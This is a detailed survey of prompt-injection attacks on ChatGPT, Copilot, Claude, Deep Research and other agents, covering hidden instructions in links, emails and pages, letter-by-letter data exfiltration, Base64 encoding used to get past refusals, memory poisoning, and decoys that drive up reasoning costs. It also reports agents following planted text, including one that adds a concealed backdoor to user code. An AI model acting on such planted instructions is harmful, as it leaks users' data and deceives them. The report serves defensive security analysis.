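Businesses already use prompt links to market to real users. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in links that passed through email. The companies presented them as share links or as buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompts combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. All the companies were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons, so a website owner needs no special skill.

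Microsoft counted prompts rather than clicks, and found that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time. Its figures are evidence that companies tried to influence assistants, but they don't measure how many people got biased advice. The count probably also misses many buttons that appeared only on websites.

A user could check the prompt in a button's link by hovering over the button and reading the address, but long prompts are tedious to read this way because web addresses replace spaces and much punctuation with codes. People on phones usually can't hover at all.

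### Seven flaws in ChatGPT

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including the prompt link and the use of Bing links to bypass OpenAI's image filter. The researchers did most of their work on GPT-4o, then repeated several of the attacks on GPT-5.

ChatGPT sent the text in a prompt link to the model as soon as the page loaded. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the link could also set the model and turn on web search. An attacker could make the prompt look harmless by asking only for a summary of a web page and putting the real instructions on that page.

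Tenable reported the flaw to OpenAI on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that all users had the fix, but Tenable found on 6 May that the attack still worked. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had added protections based on Sec-Fetch-Site, a header that browsers attach to requests. The header shows whether a request came from the same site, another site or directly from the user, so ChatGPT can block a prompt from running automatically when the user clicked a link on another site.

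This is a fixed rule, like the origin check that MathLive added later, but it may be weaker for links opened from outside the browser. A link opened from a separate mail program can carry the same label as an address the user typed, and the advisory does not explain how ChatGPT handles that case.

### Instructions passed from one model to another

When ChatGPT opens a web page, the model that talks to the user delegates the reading to a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT. OpenAI gave SearchGPT no access to the user's memories or conversation. The researchers found it extremely easy to mislead SearchGPT with text on a page, but in theory that should not have mattered much, because it had no private data to leak.

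Tenable got around the separation with a technique it calls conversation injection:

1. The attacker posts a comment containing instructions under a blog article.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to summarise the article.
3. SearchGPT reads the comment and, as instructed, ends its summary with a new set of instructions.
4. The summary becomes part of the conversation.
5. The user sends another message, and the main model reads the whole conversation and follows the instructions.

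OpenAI's separation kept SearchGPT from reading the user's data, but SearchGPT's output still had to go back to the main model because the user wanted a summary. The instructions reached the main model in one of ChatGPT's own replies, and Tenable says the model did not identify SearchGPT as their source. An attacker who only wanted to deceive the user could skip the last step and have SearchGPT add a link to a malicious site at the end of the summary.

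To get data out, the researchers used images behind Bing links, which OpenAI's filter accepted. They could not add text to a Bing link without breaking it, so they got Bing to index one page for each letter of the alphabet. The main model then spelled out the data as a series of images. "Hello" took five images, and a 25-character email address would take about 25 if the attacker also had pages for the dot and the @ sign. This method is slow but good enough to extract a name or a short fact from the user's memories.

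The new instructions would have looked odd at the end of a summary, so Tenable's researchers also needed to hide them. They found a fault in how ChatGPT's web page displayed code. In Markdown, a block of code begins with a line of special symbols, which can also include the name of a programming language. ChatGPT's page didn't show anything after the first word on that line. The researchers put the instructions there, so the model received them but the user couldn't see them without copying the reply.

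### Which flaws OpenAI fixed

Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* notes that the company did not name the ones that remained in GPT-5. Tenable's advisories and the labels on its demonstrations partly indicate which ones remained as of November 2025.

| Finding | What an attacker could do | Status |
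|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a page's comments | Mislead ChatGPT when a user asked for a summary | Worked with GPT-5 |
| Instructions in search results | Mislead ChatGPT when a user only asked a question | Worked with GPT-5 |
| Prompt link | Run a prompt when a user clicked | OpenAI reported new protections in July 2025 |
| Bing links | Get past the filter for links and images | Worked with GPT-5 |
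| Conversation injection | Pass instructions from SearchGPT to the main model | Worked with GPT-5 |
| Hidden text in code blocks | Keep those instructions off the screen | Worked with GPT-5 |
| Instructions saved to memory | Continue the attack in later conversations | Demonstrated only with GPT-4o |

OpenAI also told Tenable in July 2025 that it had improved its link filter, but the Bing links still worked with GPT-5, which came out the following month.

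Tenable's advisory on conversation injection, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, suggests that OpenAI was slow to respond. Tenable sent the full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for an update six times between January and March 2025. The advisory records no reply to these requests and no fix.

Tenable gives no success rates, and it tested the search attack under easy conditions. The researchers built a website about their own team, the "LLM Ninjas", and asked ChatGPT about that team, so their page had little competition in the search results. An attacker targeting a popular subject would first have to get a page ranked high enough for SearchGPT to open it.

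### Reprompt

In *Reprompt* (January 2026), the security company Varonis described an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that began with a prompt link. According to Varonis, Copilot ran the text in the link immediately, in the session of whoever had clicked it. The researchers wanted Copilot to send private data to their server by opening a web address that contained the data.

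Copilot had two protections against this. It usually refused to open an address unless it had a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address first. The researchers got around the refusal by disguising the request as a puzzle about a picture of a bird. The check for sensitive data covered only the first request, so they told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In a test with an invented secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first attempt and left it in on the second.

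When Copilot opened the first address, the server's reply contained the next instruction and a new address for the answer. In the example that Varonis published, the server requested the user's local time, then their location, then everything Copilot had learned about them, and finally a summary of their last conversation. Because these requests came from the server, a security team that examined the link afterwards would have found only the opening request, not what the attacker wanted to steal.

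Check Point's cross-account attack also kept the command separate from the planted instruction, but its published demonstration had only one round. In Reprompt, the attacker could continue for several rounds without another message from the victim and base each question on the previous answer. For instance, if Copilot revealed that the victim worked in banking, the attacker could ask about clients next.

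Closing the chat did not stop the theft. The victim's signed-in session stayed valid, and Copilot kept working on the prompt it had already received. Copilot probably made its requests from Microsoft's servers rather than the victim's browser, which would explain why it no longer needed the open tab and why, according to Varonis, monitoring software on the victim's computer would not have detected the leak.

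The attack needed no connected apps. Varonis says an attacker could ask Copilot where the user lived, what holidays they had planned or which files they had opened that day. Its claim that the attacker could take any amount or type of data is too strong, because Copilot could pass on only what it could read in that session. The attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

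According to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, Varonis reported the attack to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and it was fixed on 13 January 2026. Varonis does not mention any use against real users. It advises people to read a pre-filled prompt before running it, which is sensible when the assistant waits for the user to submit the prompt, but Reprompt gives its targets no chance to read it first.

### Later attacks on Copilot

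United Nations University's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out* describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal, called CoSnitch. Varonis discovered both CoSnitch and Reprompt, but they are separate flaws. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (18 August 2026), an ordinary prompt link by then only filled in Copilot's message box, but the prompt ran by itself if the link also contained a second setting that Microsoft had not documented.

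The researchers learned about this setting from Copilot. They asked why a link could not run a prompt without the user's approval, and used each refusal to form their next question. While explaining the protections, Copilot named the setting and described how Microsoft had supposedly disabled it. The researchers built a link with the setting in it, and the prompt ran, so the setting still worked. A model's description of its own system is weak evidence, as Check Point's "personal doctor" showed, but an attacker can easily test it.

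CoSnitch could reach more data than Reprompt because it used connected apps, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. In one test, Copilot found an email containing a password. The attack then encoded the stolen text in Base64, partly to get past filters that look for passwords, and had Copilot open a web address containing the encoded text. The request looked to a network monitor like any other page Copilot had opened to summarise. The researchers also found that a web page could save instructions to Copilot's memory.

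Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Copilot Personal remained open to a one-click attack for seven months after the Reprompt fix. United Nations University says neither company has found evidence of attacks on real users. The university's advice to update or reinstall Copilot seems unnecessary, since Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says customers don't need to do anything.

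*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a similar attack on business users, which used a prompt link for the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The link made Copilot find an email and put its subject line, which might include a login code, into the address of an image. Microsoft's page converted such images into harmless text only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Mayraz had exploited a similar delay in GitLab's Duo.

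The page also loaded images only from approved sites, but these included Bing. Bing's image search opens any picture address it receives, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server. OpenAI's filter had also allowed Bing, and in both cases the attackers used an ordinary Bing feature to reach a site the filter would have blocked. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and has fixed it.

### When the screen and the context differ

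The conversation on screen can differ from the model's context, and Tenable's code-block fault is one example. Both come from the same stored text, but the web page formats that text and may leave some of it out, while the model receives the original characters. A user who reads everything on screen can therefore miss an instruction that the model receives.

Reading a shared conversation before continuing it is less useful if the page can hide some of the text. Tenable did not test the display fault it found in a shared chat, but a stranger who got ChatGPT to write such a code block might have been able to share the chat. Readers who checked every earlier turn would then have seen nothing wrong. An operator can prevent this by displaying all the text in the conversation or by removing hidden text before the model reads it.

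Claude's website had a similar fault in its message box. A prompt link filled in the box without sending the message, and according to Oasis Security, the user was meant to review the text and then press Enter. Luz (2026) explains in *Claudy Day* that certain HTML tags in the link were invisible in the box, although Claude read them. An attacker could hide instructions in these tags, and even a user who reviewed the prompt carefully would have sent them.

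The hidden instructions could make Claude search the user's past conversations, write the sensitive parts to a file and upload it to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude's sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed connections to Anthropic's developer service, which stores files. As in Check Point's attack on ChatGPT, the data left through the operator's own infrastructure. The Hacker News had already listed an attack using the same file service, called Claude Pirate, in November 2025. When Oasis Security published its findings in March 2026, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-tag flaw and was still working on the other problems.

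In *PromptFiction*, Oasis Security then described a link that opened Claude's desktop app and sent the prompt immediately, without waiting for the user. The prompt appeared in the conversation, but the app folded long messages and showed only the first lines. The researchers' prompt began with a harmless request for a picture made of typed characters, and the attack instructions came further down. The user could have found them by clicking "show more", but had little reason to.

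One of these instructions asked Claude to make any program it wrote later in the session connect to the attacker's computer. The prompt described the connection as a debugging feature that the user wanted and that Claude did not need to mention. When the user asked for a program that checked news feeds, Claude included the connection. This attack required an extension that lets Claude read and write files on the user's computer. The extension could ask for approval before saving a file, but the user would have approved, having just asked for that file. Running the program would have let the attacker run code on the user's computer.

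Anthropic fixed the automatic sending in version 1.1.2321 of the app, which fills in the prompt and waits for the user to send it. Claude's website already worked that way when Luz hid instructions in the message box, so the extra step protects users only if they can see the whole prompt in the box.

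## Deep Research and the instructions hidden in email

Anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in that person's inbox. Most of the attacks so far needed the victim to open a link, a shared chat or a custom GPT, but an assistant that reads email can come across a stranger's instructions without the victim opening any of these. In 2025 the security company Radware used this in an attack on Deep Research that it named ShadowLeak. After OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, Radware got around the fix with a second attack, ZombieAgent, which also worked in ordinary chats.

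### One request, many pages

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a run takes between five and 30 minutes. The agent reads websites, articles and PDFs, and the user's email if they have connected it, then writes a report with links to its sources.

In an ordinary chat, the user reads each reply and can stop if something looks odd. After starting a Deep Research run, the user normally reads only the report, which may not mention a page that the agent opened to send out stolen data.

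Reading more also raises the chance of meeting a hostile text. If a share q of all items contains planted instructions, the chance that a run of n items includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If one item in a thousand is hostile, an assistant that reads three items has a 0.3% chance of reading a hostile one, while an agent that reads 200 has an 18% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because an agent chooses its reading by topic, and an attacker who knows the topic can raise the odds that the agent reads a hostile item.

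*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that an attack on an agent that operates websites may have to make the agent click something, whereas a research agent only has to read the planted text. It also cites a large survey of real web pages in which most of the planted instructions were invisible to human readers. With email, the attacker doesn't need the agent to find the right page, because the message goes straight to the victim's inbox.

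### ShadowLeak step by step

Radware's demonstration concerned an employee whose inbox contained a colleague's personal details.

1. The attacker sends an email that looks like a routine note about a company restructuring. It also contains instructions for the assistant, which the attacker can hide in tiny type or white text on a white background.
2. The inbox already contains a real message from the personnel department with a new employee's name and home address.
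3. The user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source on the new employee process.
4. The agent reads both messages. Following the hidden instructions, it takes the name and home address from the real one and adds them to a web address that supposedly belongs to a staff directory.
5. The agent opens that web address, and the attacker's server records the data.

Radware calls this attack zero-click because the user never has to open the hostile email. The user still has to start a Deep Research run that includes that email, with both Gmail and web access switched on.

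The request in the demonstration also suited the attacker, because an agent that has to check every source about new employees could easily treat a staff directory as part of the job. Radware gives no separate results for narrower requests, such as a list of the day's meetings.

The researchers tested Gmail but expected the same method to work with other connected apps. An attacker could put the instructions in a calendar invitation, a shared PDF or a project description on GitHub, all of which Deep Research could read.

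### How the researchers got past the refusals

The first attempts failed. The agent refused when an email plainly told it to send personal details to an outside address, and also when the researchers presented the transfer as something the user had requested. When it found a suspicious web address, it searched for information about the address instead of opening it.

The researchers then asked the agent what tools it had and learned of one that opened web addresses directly. Deep Research also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them follow each step. An email that named the tool worked some of the time. An email that also told the agent to retry and blamed failures on the connection worked better, but the agent sometimes opened the address without adding the data.

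The last obstacle was the agent's refusal to put readable personal details in a web address. The researchers told it to encode them in Base64 first, supposedly for security. In Base64, "Ana" becomes "QW5h", which anyone can turn back into "Ana". According to Radware, the model encoded the details before passing on the request, so the part of the system that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string.

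The email also used tricks familiar from fraud against people. It claimed that the assistant had permission, that the information was public and that the report would be incomplete without the lookup.

Radware reports a 100% success rate "in repeated tests" for the final version but does not give the number of tests. Ten successes in ten tests would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. A hundred in a hundred would lower that limit to about 3%.

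A separate advisory, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports that a simple instruction with a plain web address worked roughly half the time. The success rate rose considerably when the researchers added urgency and made the address look like part of a compliance check. This is hard to reconcile with the technical account, in which the direct approach failed outright, though the "simple" version may already have included some of the later tricks. Because the wording mattered so much, the 100% figure applies only to Radware's best email against the version of Deep Research available at the time.

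### Why the user's own defences missed the leak

When an attacker hides data in an image address, the user's browser usually requests the image, so the data leaves from the user's device. In ShadowLeak, a browsing tool on OpenAI's servers made the request.

The agent's request travels from OpenAI's data centre to the attacker's server, so an employer can't detect or block it by checking web traffic at the edge of its network, installing monitoring software on laptops or restricting what browsers can load. Even if the employer had blocked the attacker's domain on the office network, the agent could still have opened it.

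The attacker could also send the data to more places. OpenAI's filter restricted the image addresses that ChatGPT could display, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open, so an attacker did not need to go through an approved site such as Bing.

Radware says the user saw no sign of the leak. Deep Research displayed parts of its reasoning, so someone who followed the whole run might have noticed an odd step. But few people would watch for half an hour, and the step could have looked like part of the research.

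Radware suggests that employers remove invisible text from email before an assistant reads it. This would not remove instructions in normal type at the bottom of a long thread. The company has more confidence in software that compares an agent's actions with the user's request and blocks actions that don't match. It was recruiting customers to test its product for protecting agents, so it had a commercial interest in this advice.

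Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August without telling the researchers, then confirmed it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. They describe no attacks on real users, but Radware says an affected organisation would have had no evidence to examine.

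### ZombieAgent and the fixed addresses

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as it had received it, even when told to add to it. This would have stopped ShadowLeak, in which the agent had to attach the stolen details to the attacker's address.

For ZombieAgent, the researchers put a list of complete web addresses in the email, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. Suppose the attacker wants to know where Ana is going and the answer in her inbox is "Lisbon". ChatGPT opens the addresses for L, I, S, B, O and N in that order. It obeys OpenAI's rule because it opens each address exactly as it appears in the email, and the attacker reads the word in the server's log.

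The rule controlled what ChatGPT could write in an address, but ChatGPT could still choose which address to open. A choice among 36 addresses carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits of information. Even two addresses would be enough, one for 0 and one for 1, although each letter or digit would then take up to six requests. The rule slowed the theft but could not stop it as long as an attacker could supply several addresses and see which ones ChatGPT opened.

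Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also made a separate address for each character in each position. "Lisbon" becomes L0, I1, S2, B3, O4 and N5. To send letters and digits in blocks of ten characters, the attacker needs 360 addresses. A list that long would look strange in an email, but the attacker can hide it in invisible text.

The basic trick was already public. In 2023, Rehberger had sent the word "hi" to his server as two separate pictures, one for each letter. An email of 1,000 characters would take 1,000 requests, so an attacker would probably use the trick for names, login codes and other short facts.

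Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, 23 days after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved. Three days later, Radware sent an improved version and reported a 100% success rate, again without stating the number of trials. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, almost 12 weeks after the first report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

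*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link appeared in a public index or the user had supplied it. Later that month, OpenAI described a similar check for agents in general. A web crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses it finds on the public web, and an agent opens an address automatically only if the crawler has recorded it. Otherwise, the agent looks for another site or the user gets a warning.

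The new check should stop an attacker who creates a set of web addresses for one email. A more patient attacker might publish an ordinary page for each letter and wait for the crawler to record them all, much as Tenable did with Bing's index. Each address would be public and contain no private data, but the order in which the agent opened them could still spell out a name. OpenAI presents the check as one of several layers of protection, and its post does not discuss this possibility.

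### Instructions saved to memory

The email attack stole data once. To make the theft continue, the researchers used ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default.

OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connected app, so a hostile email could not plant a lasting instruction. OpenAI also blocked ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web address if the address came from memory.

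The researchers found that ChatGPT could also work in the opposite order, reading memory and then a connected app, and that instructions in an uploaded file could change memory. The attacker therefore had to send the victim a file and get them to upload it to ChatGPT once. The file made ChatGPT save two rules to memory. The first was to look for an email with a particular subject whenever the user sent a message, and to carry out the instructions in that email. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

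The web addresses stayed in the email, so OpenAI's ban on opening addresses from memory did not apply. From then on, even in new chats, ChatGPT read the rules and leaked data before answering the user. The attacker could presumably change the task later by sending another email with the same subject.

Radware also showed that an attacker could do harm without stealing data. The researchers altered a medical history stored in memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice based on it. Restricting web addresses would not prevent this.

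Other agents have had similar memory problems. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on AI agents that four research teams demonstrated within ten days in July.

### Could it spread by email?

Radware also adapted ZombieAgent to find new victims. The hostile email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect recent email addresses from the inbox and spell them out to the attacker's server, marking the end of each with a special character. The server then sent the same hostile email to everyone on the list.

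Radware compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its advisory, *ZombieAgent* (2026), says a compromised agent can forward the attack itself, but in the technical account the attacker's server sends the emails. That means new victims receive mail from an outside server, which a spam filter may block, rather than from a colleague's account.

Whether the attack would keep spreading depends on how many recipients use ChatGPT with their email. If each affected mailbox supplies X new addresses and a share p of those recipients later ask ChatGPT something that makes it read the hostile email, each case leads to about X × p more. If p is one in 20, the attack dies out with ten addresses per mailbox, because each case leads to only half a new one, but grows with 50, because each case leads to two and a half. However, 50 addresses of 25 characters each would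 take at least 1,250 requests from one inbox, which OpenAI might notice. Radware demonstrated the mechanism but reports no test of how far it would spread in a real organisation.

Radware does not document any real victims either. In its press release (Radware, 2026), a company executive said that attackers "are already exploiting" the blind spot created by AI agents. The release's legal notice specifically lists this remark as a forward-looking statement that could turn out to be wrong.

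### Whether the long run mattered

ZombieAgent makes it doubtful that ShadowLeak depended on a long run. Any request involving Gmail could set off the later attack, and the technical account does not mention Deep Research as a requirement. Published descriptions of the target differ. A wire-service copy of the January release, also by Radware (2026), and Security Boulevard's *Radware Discloses ZombieAgent Technique to Compromise AI Agents* (2026) both name the Deep Research agent. The copy on Radware's own site refers to all ChatGPT models, which fits the technical account better.

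Other assistants have leaked data during short tasks. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary of recent messages. One hostile email made the assistant send content from dozens of other emails, including medical and legal ones, to a Google form through an image address. The assistant's developer has fixed the flaw. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which Google's assistant put a user's saved information and location into a web address and opened it. Tenable says Google has fixed that flaw too.

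Researchers have also tested this kind of leak in systems without a research mode. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) used an agent that could search the web and read a company's private data. The researchers hid instructions in a partial copy of a Wikipedia article, and the agent used the same web tool to read the page and send the data out. *Silent Egress* (2026) used a small model limited to 512 output tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. The test put the sensitive data directly in the model's context, which made the attack easier.

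The basic attack requires private data, text from a stranger and a way to send data out. ShadowLeak suggests several ways a long run helped, though the attack does not require one.

Deep Research's long run time left room for retries. OpenAI's restrictions did not block every attempt, and the hostile email told the agent to keep trying. If one attempt in five succeeds and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Ten failed page visits might noticeably delay a quick chat but would hardly matter in a 20-minute run.

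The task also gave the agent a reason to visit unfamiliar websites. A research report normally requires the web, unlike an inbox summary, and the hostile email presented the lookup as necessary for a complete report. Because the request was broad, the agent was also more likely to read the hostile email and the message with the personal details in the same run.

None of this shows how much Deep Research's longer run raised the attack's success rate. Radware did not publish a comparison of the same email in Deep Research and in an ordinary chat with the same apps connected. Both would have to use the same model, because a difference in resistance between models could be mistaken for an effect of the longer run.

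Research agents can also leak private information without any planted instruction. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes MosaicLeaks, a test by Gurung and colleagues with 1,001 tasks that required agents to combine private company documents with public web pages. A second model, acting as an eavesdropper, was given only the agents' search queries. It could infer what the agents were researching, the answers to private questions, and claims made in the documents.

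An agent preparing for a merger, for example, might search for one company's debts, another's patents and the competition rules that apply to both. Each query looks harmless but gives an eavesdropper another clue, and together the queries could reveal the deal. The agents that did better at their tasks tended to put more context into their queries and so leaked more.

### Attacks on other companies' agents

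Cyber Security News' *Google’s Gemini Deep Research Tool Gains Access to Gmail* reports that Gemini Deep Research can also combine data from Gmail, Google Drive and Google Chat with information from public websites. ShadowLeak exploited much the same access, but this does not show that the same attack would work on Gemini, since Google may restrict what the agent opens or sends.

The closest published attack on Gemini, GeminiJack, targeted the search feature of Google's business assistant. SC Media explains that the assistant followed both the user's request and the attacker's, searching Gmail, calendars and documents for whatever the attacker wanted. The attack then sent the results out through an image address. Google has fixed the flaw.

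In 2026 researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that carries out tasks for its users, through its connection to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* explains that Manus detected an ordinary hidden instruction and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a short program with JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters. Manus decoded the program and ran it on its server, and only then warned the user. The program was harmless, so the researchers demonstrated code execution but not email theft. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

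Zenity, another security company, described a more extensive attack on Anthropic's browser agent, which works in the user's own signed-in browser. According to SecurityWeek, an attack sent by email could copy the user's inbox and share every file in their Google Drive with the attacker. It could also trigger a password reset on Slack or X and have the agent watch Gmail for the verification code. Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative".

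xAI's Grok was still open to an attack when the researchers' findings became public. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that encrypted instructions could make Grok send out a user's chats and other personal information. xAI had known since June, but the attack still worked on 20 August.

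## What longer reasoning does to cost and to resistance

ShadowLeak used Deep Research's long running time to steal data. A stranger can also plant text just to make a model reason for longer. The user still gets a correct answer and nobody steals data, but whoever pays for the computing gets a larger bill.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues demonstrated this in *OverThink* (2025) with puzzles hidden in web pages. They first released the study in February 2025 and have since added newer models.

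### A puzzle inside a web page

A reasoning model writes more intermediate text when a task seems harder. Model companies charge developers per token for this text, as they do for the answer, even if nobody sees it.

The attacker puts a decoy problem on a page that an assistant is likely to read. In one example, a user asked what year the first human landed on Mars, and the model received an encyclopedia article on the subject. The model normally used 384 reasoning tokens for this question, but it used 10,624 when the article contained a decoy. It still answered correctly that nobody has landed there.

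A Sudoku was a better decoy than harder problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three models used an average of 21,080 tokens on the Sudoku and 8,923 on the Olympiad problems. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with many small, checkable steps lets the model find mistakes, go back and try again. Most of their tests used Markov decision processes, which are problems about choosing the best actions as a system moves between states with different rewards. They had a language model write variations and kept those that produced the longest reasoning.

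The decoy also has to stay out of the answer. When the hidden text only instructed the model to solve a puzzle and not mention it, the model tended to ignore the puzzle. So the researchers made the puzzle's result determine a small detail of the answer, such as one inconspicuous word. This did not always work. In one failed attempt, the model's reasoning included a remark that the task "appears inappropriate".

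An attacker can paste a general decoy into any page. A tailored decoy takes more effort, because the attacker works it into the facts on one page, but it is harder to remove without losing those facts.

### How much longer the models reasoned

The largest test used a general decoy on nine models. The researchers took 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD, whose factual questions a model can answer from sources such as Wikipedia. They also took 150 longer problems from MuSR, 50 each about murder mysteries, the location of objects and the allocation of people to teams.

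| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR | Correct on FreshQA, without and with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 13× | 46× | 6–10× | 91%, 95% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 4× | 35× | 5–8× | 88%, 84% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 9× | 36× | 5–12× | 78%, 77% |
| GPT-5 | 6× | 20× | 5–7× | 84%, 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6× | 20× | 1–2× | 89%, 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 13× | 39× | 3–6× | 76%, 72% |
| Claude 3.7 | 5× | 20× | 3× | 78%, 83% |
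| Grok | 11× | 27× | 7–11× | 73%, 70% |
| Mistral | 3× | 13× | 3–5× | 60%, 60% |

The 46-fold increase overstates the decoy's effect because SQuAD's questions are easy. The decoy raised o1's reasoning tokens from about 160 to 7,440 on SQuAD and from 570 to 7,150 on FreshQA. It added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the multiple mostly depends on how many tokens the model would have written without it.

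Accuracy usually changed by only a few points, but Grok's fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD, and Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, a difference of seven questions out of 50.

### What one question costs

GPT-5 used about 560 reasoning tokens on an ordinary FreshQA question and 3,610 with the decoy. At the price Kumar and colleagues give, $10 per million output tokens, the extra cost is:

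(3,610 − 560) × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0305

If a popular page affected a million questions, the extra three cents per question would add up to about $30,500, which the developer would pay on top of the $5,600 that the reasoning would normally have cost. The decoy also lengthens the input, but only by about 380 tokens.

When someone has a flat-rate subscription, the company running the assistant pays this bill, but the subscriber waits longer. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, 3,050 extra tokens take about half a minute. A user or developer can also reach an output limit and get an incomplete or empty reply, and long requests can delay other people's requests.

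As in many of the earlier cases, the attack enters through a page, and it starts when a question makes the assistant read that page. It needs no connected app and no way to send data out. The study describes only tests, with no known use against real users.

### Newer models and coding agents

Later models were no better at resisting the decoys. On the same kind of test, o3-mini used 2,180 tokens under attack and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude 3.7 used 1,710, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. Fable 5's output costs $50 per million tokens, so the reasoning for one attacked question would cost 19.5 cents. These token counts are totals, so some of the increase for Fable 5 may come from reasoning it would have done without a decoy.

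Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in projects for programming agents, including skill files (reusable instructions for an agent). The decoys increased reasoning 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model Kimi K2.6. The abstract gives a figure of up to 17 times, but the detailed results don't support that average. Every agent's program still passed its tests. The agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the decoy puzzle, which a programmer might notice in the project folder.

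In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) lengthened reasoning differently, by altering the logic of mathematics problems so that they no longer quite made sense. Outputs were up to 26.1 times as long. Inputs they developed against a small model also worked on large commercial ones. Kumar and colleagues object that a simple consistency check could catch such problems. An attacker would also have more trouble getting a distorted problem into someone else's chat than hiding a sound one on a web page.

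*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes ReasoningBomb, whose prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary requests. When Kumar and colleagues tried these prompts on o1 with FreshQA questions, they barely lengthened the reasoning, and the answers often strayed from the question. A prompt that causes very long reasoning when it is the whole request may do little as a passage inside an article. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, includes attacks that train a hidden trigger into the model or interfere with its ability to stop. A hidden trigger requires access to the model's training, so an attacker cannot use one just by publishing a page.

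### Why filters had trouble with the decoys

Security filters look for forbidden requests or attempts to override the user, and a decoy logic puzzle is neither. Kumar and colleagues tested Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, and none flagged it.

The next test used GPT-4o to filter out everything in the source that was irrelevant to the user's question. On MuSR, the target model normally answered 60% of questions correctly. With a tailored decoy, the filter brought the reasoning back to its usual length, but accuracy fell to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures) because the filter removed useful facts along with the decoy. With a general decoy, the filter backfired. The model still reasoned for about six times as long as usual and got every answer wrong, which would have made the attack obvious.

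Paraphrasing the source worked better against the general decoy, where it stopped the extra reasoning and accuracy was 50%. Against the tailored decoy, the model still used 1.5 times as many tokens and answered 40% of questions correctly.

Kumar and colleagues also propose, but did not test, setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, since a stranger controls the page but not the question. This should limit the cost of a question like the one about Mars, but a short question about a complicated contract may need a lot of reasoning, and the system would have to judge that before reading the contract.

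### Does more reasoning help a model refuse?

The decoys show that planted text can control how long a model reasons. It is a separate question whether long reasoning also makes a model more likely to carry out a planted action, and there are plausible arguments on both sides.

A model that reasons before acting has more opportunity to detect when an email contains an instruction the user never wanted, because it can compare that instruction with the user's original request and its own rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more generally that reasoning helps models follow the company's policies and resist attempts to bypass them.

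However, a longer run usually involves more tool calls, which give an attacker more opportunities, as with Deep Research. The model may also reason incorrectly, for instance by concluding that an odd request must have come from the user. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, found that an instruction that never succeeded in its ordinary form could succeed when written to imitate the model's own reasoning.

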